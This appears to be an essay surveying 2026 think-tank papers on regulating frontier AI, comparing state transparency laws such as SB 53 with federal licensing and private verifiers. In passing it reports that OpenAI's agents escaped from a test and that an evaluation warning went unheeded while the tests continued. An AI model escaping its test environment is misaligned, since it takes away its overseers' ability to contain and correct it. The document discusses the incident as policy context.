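The main report on the subject from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, is favourable to the state laws. Bailey (2026), in *Regulating the Frontier*, examines California, New York and Illinois. He values mandated transparency for holding developers to their safety commitments, and concludes that it is "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That reasoning would also count against writing fixed technical standards into law, so it supports SB 53 better than it supports California's November plan.

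His AEI colleague Bronwyn Howell is more doubtful. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in every industry that uses AI matters as much as managing frontier models, and that developers can't and shouldn't manage that risk alone. Hospitals, banks and power companies do have to defend themselves, whatever rules the EU or California adopts. But her argument doesn't remove the need to manage frontier models, because some catastrophic risks fall outside any regulated sector. A would-be poisoner may not work in a licensed industry, and no health or banking supervisor was responsible for the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped.

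Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, makes a similar distinction. He considers rules for the domestic use of AI feasible and already under way, but thinks structural constraints weaken traditional regulation of development at the global frontier. His argument is most convincing when applied to attempts to halt development everywhere, because a rival country can carry on. It is less convincing when applied to the duties now in force, because California can learn how an American laboratory tests its models whatever progress a Chinese one makes, and publishing a safety framework costs too little to determine who leads.

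Michelle Lopes Maldonado makes a narrower complaint about the legal definition of frontier AI in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026). She warns that an overly broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, and she wants the definition to change with the technology. This is a reason to write a better law, but it gives little support to having no law.

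Federal licensing attracts the sharpest criticism. The Cato Institute (2026) described the voluntary testing of frontier models as "a licensing system in disguise" after the Fable episode, in which officials relied on verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation appeared. Ball had made a broader argument in April in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He doubted that one licensing body could cover every risk of a general-purpose technology, and feared that the industry and its opponents would put pressure on it. But he thought Mythos had shown that laissez-faire was unlikely to work, and proposed that private organisations do much of the checking of safety claims.

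Ball has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies such organisations would check. California will begin to test his idea in January, when its voluntary framework for independent verifiers takes effect.

Howell also proposes, in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (2026), that AI leaders look for solutions themselves and stop passing the problem to politicians. OpenAI had a chance to do this in June 2026, when its staff saw a warning from the evaluation that later reached Hugging Face, but they let the tests continue.
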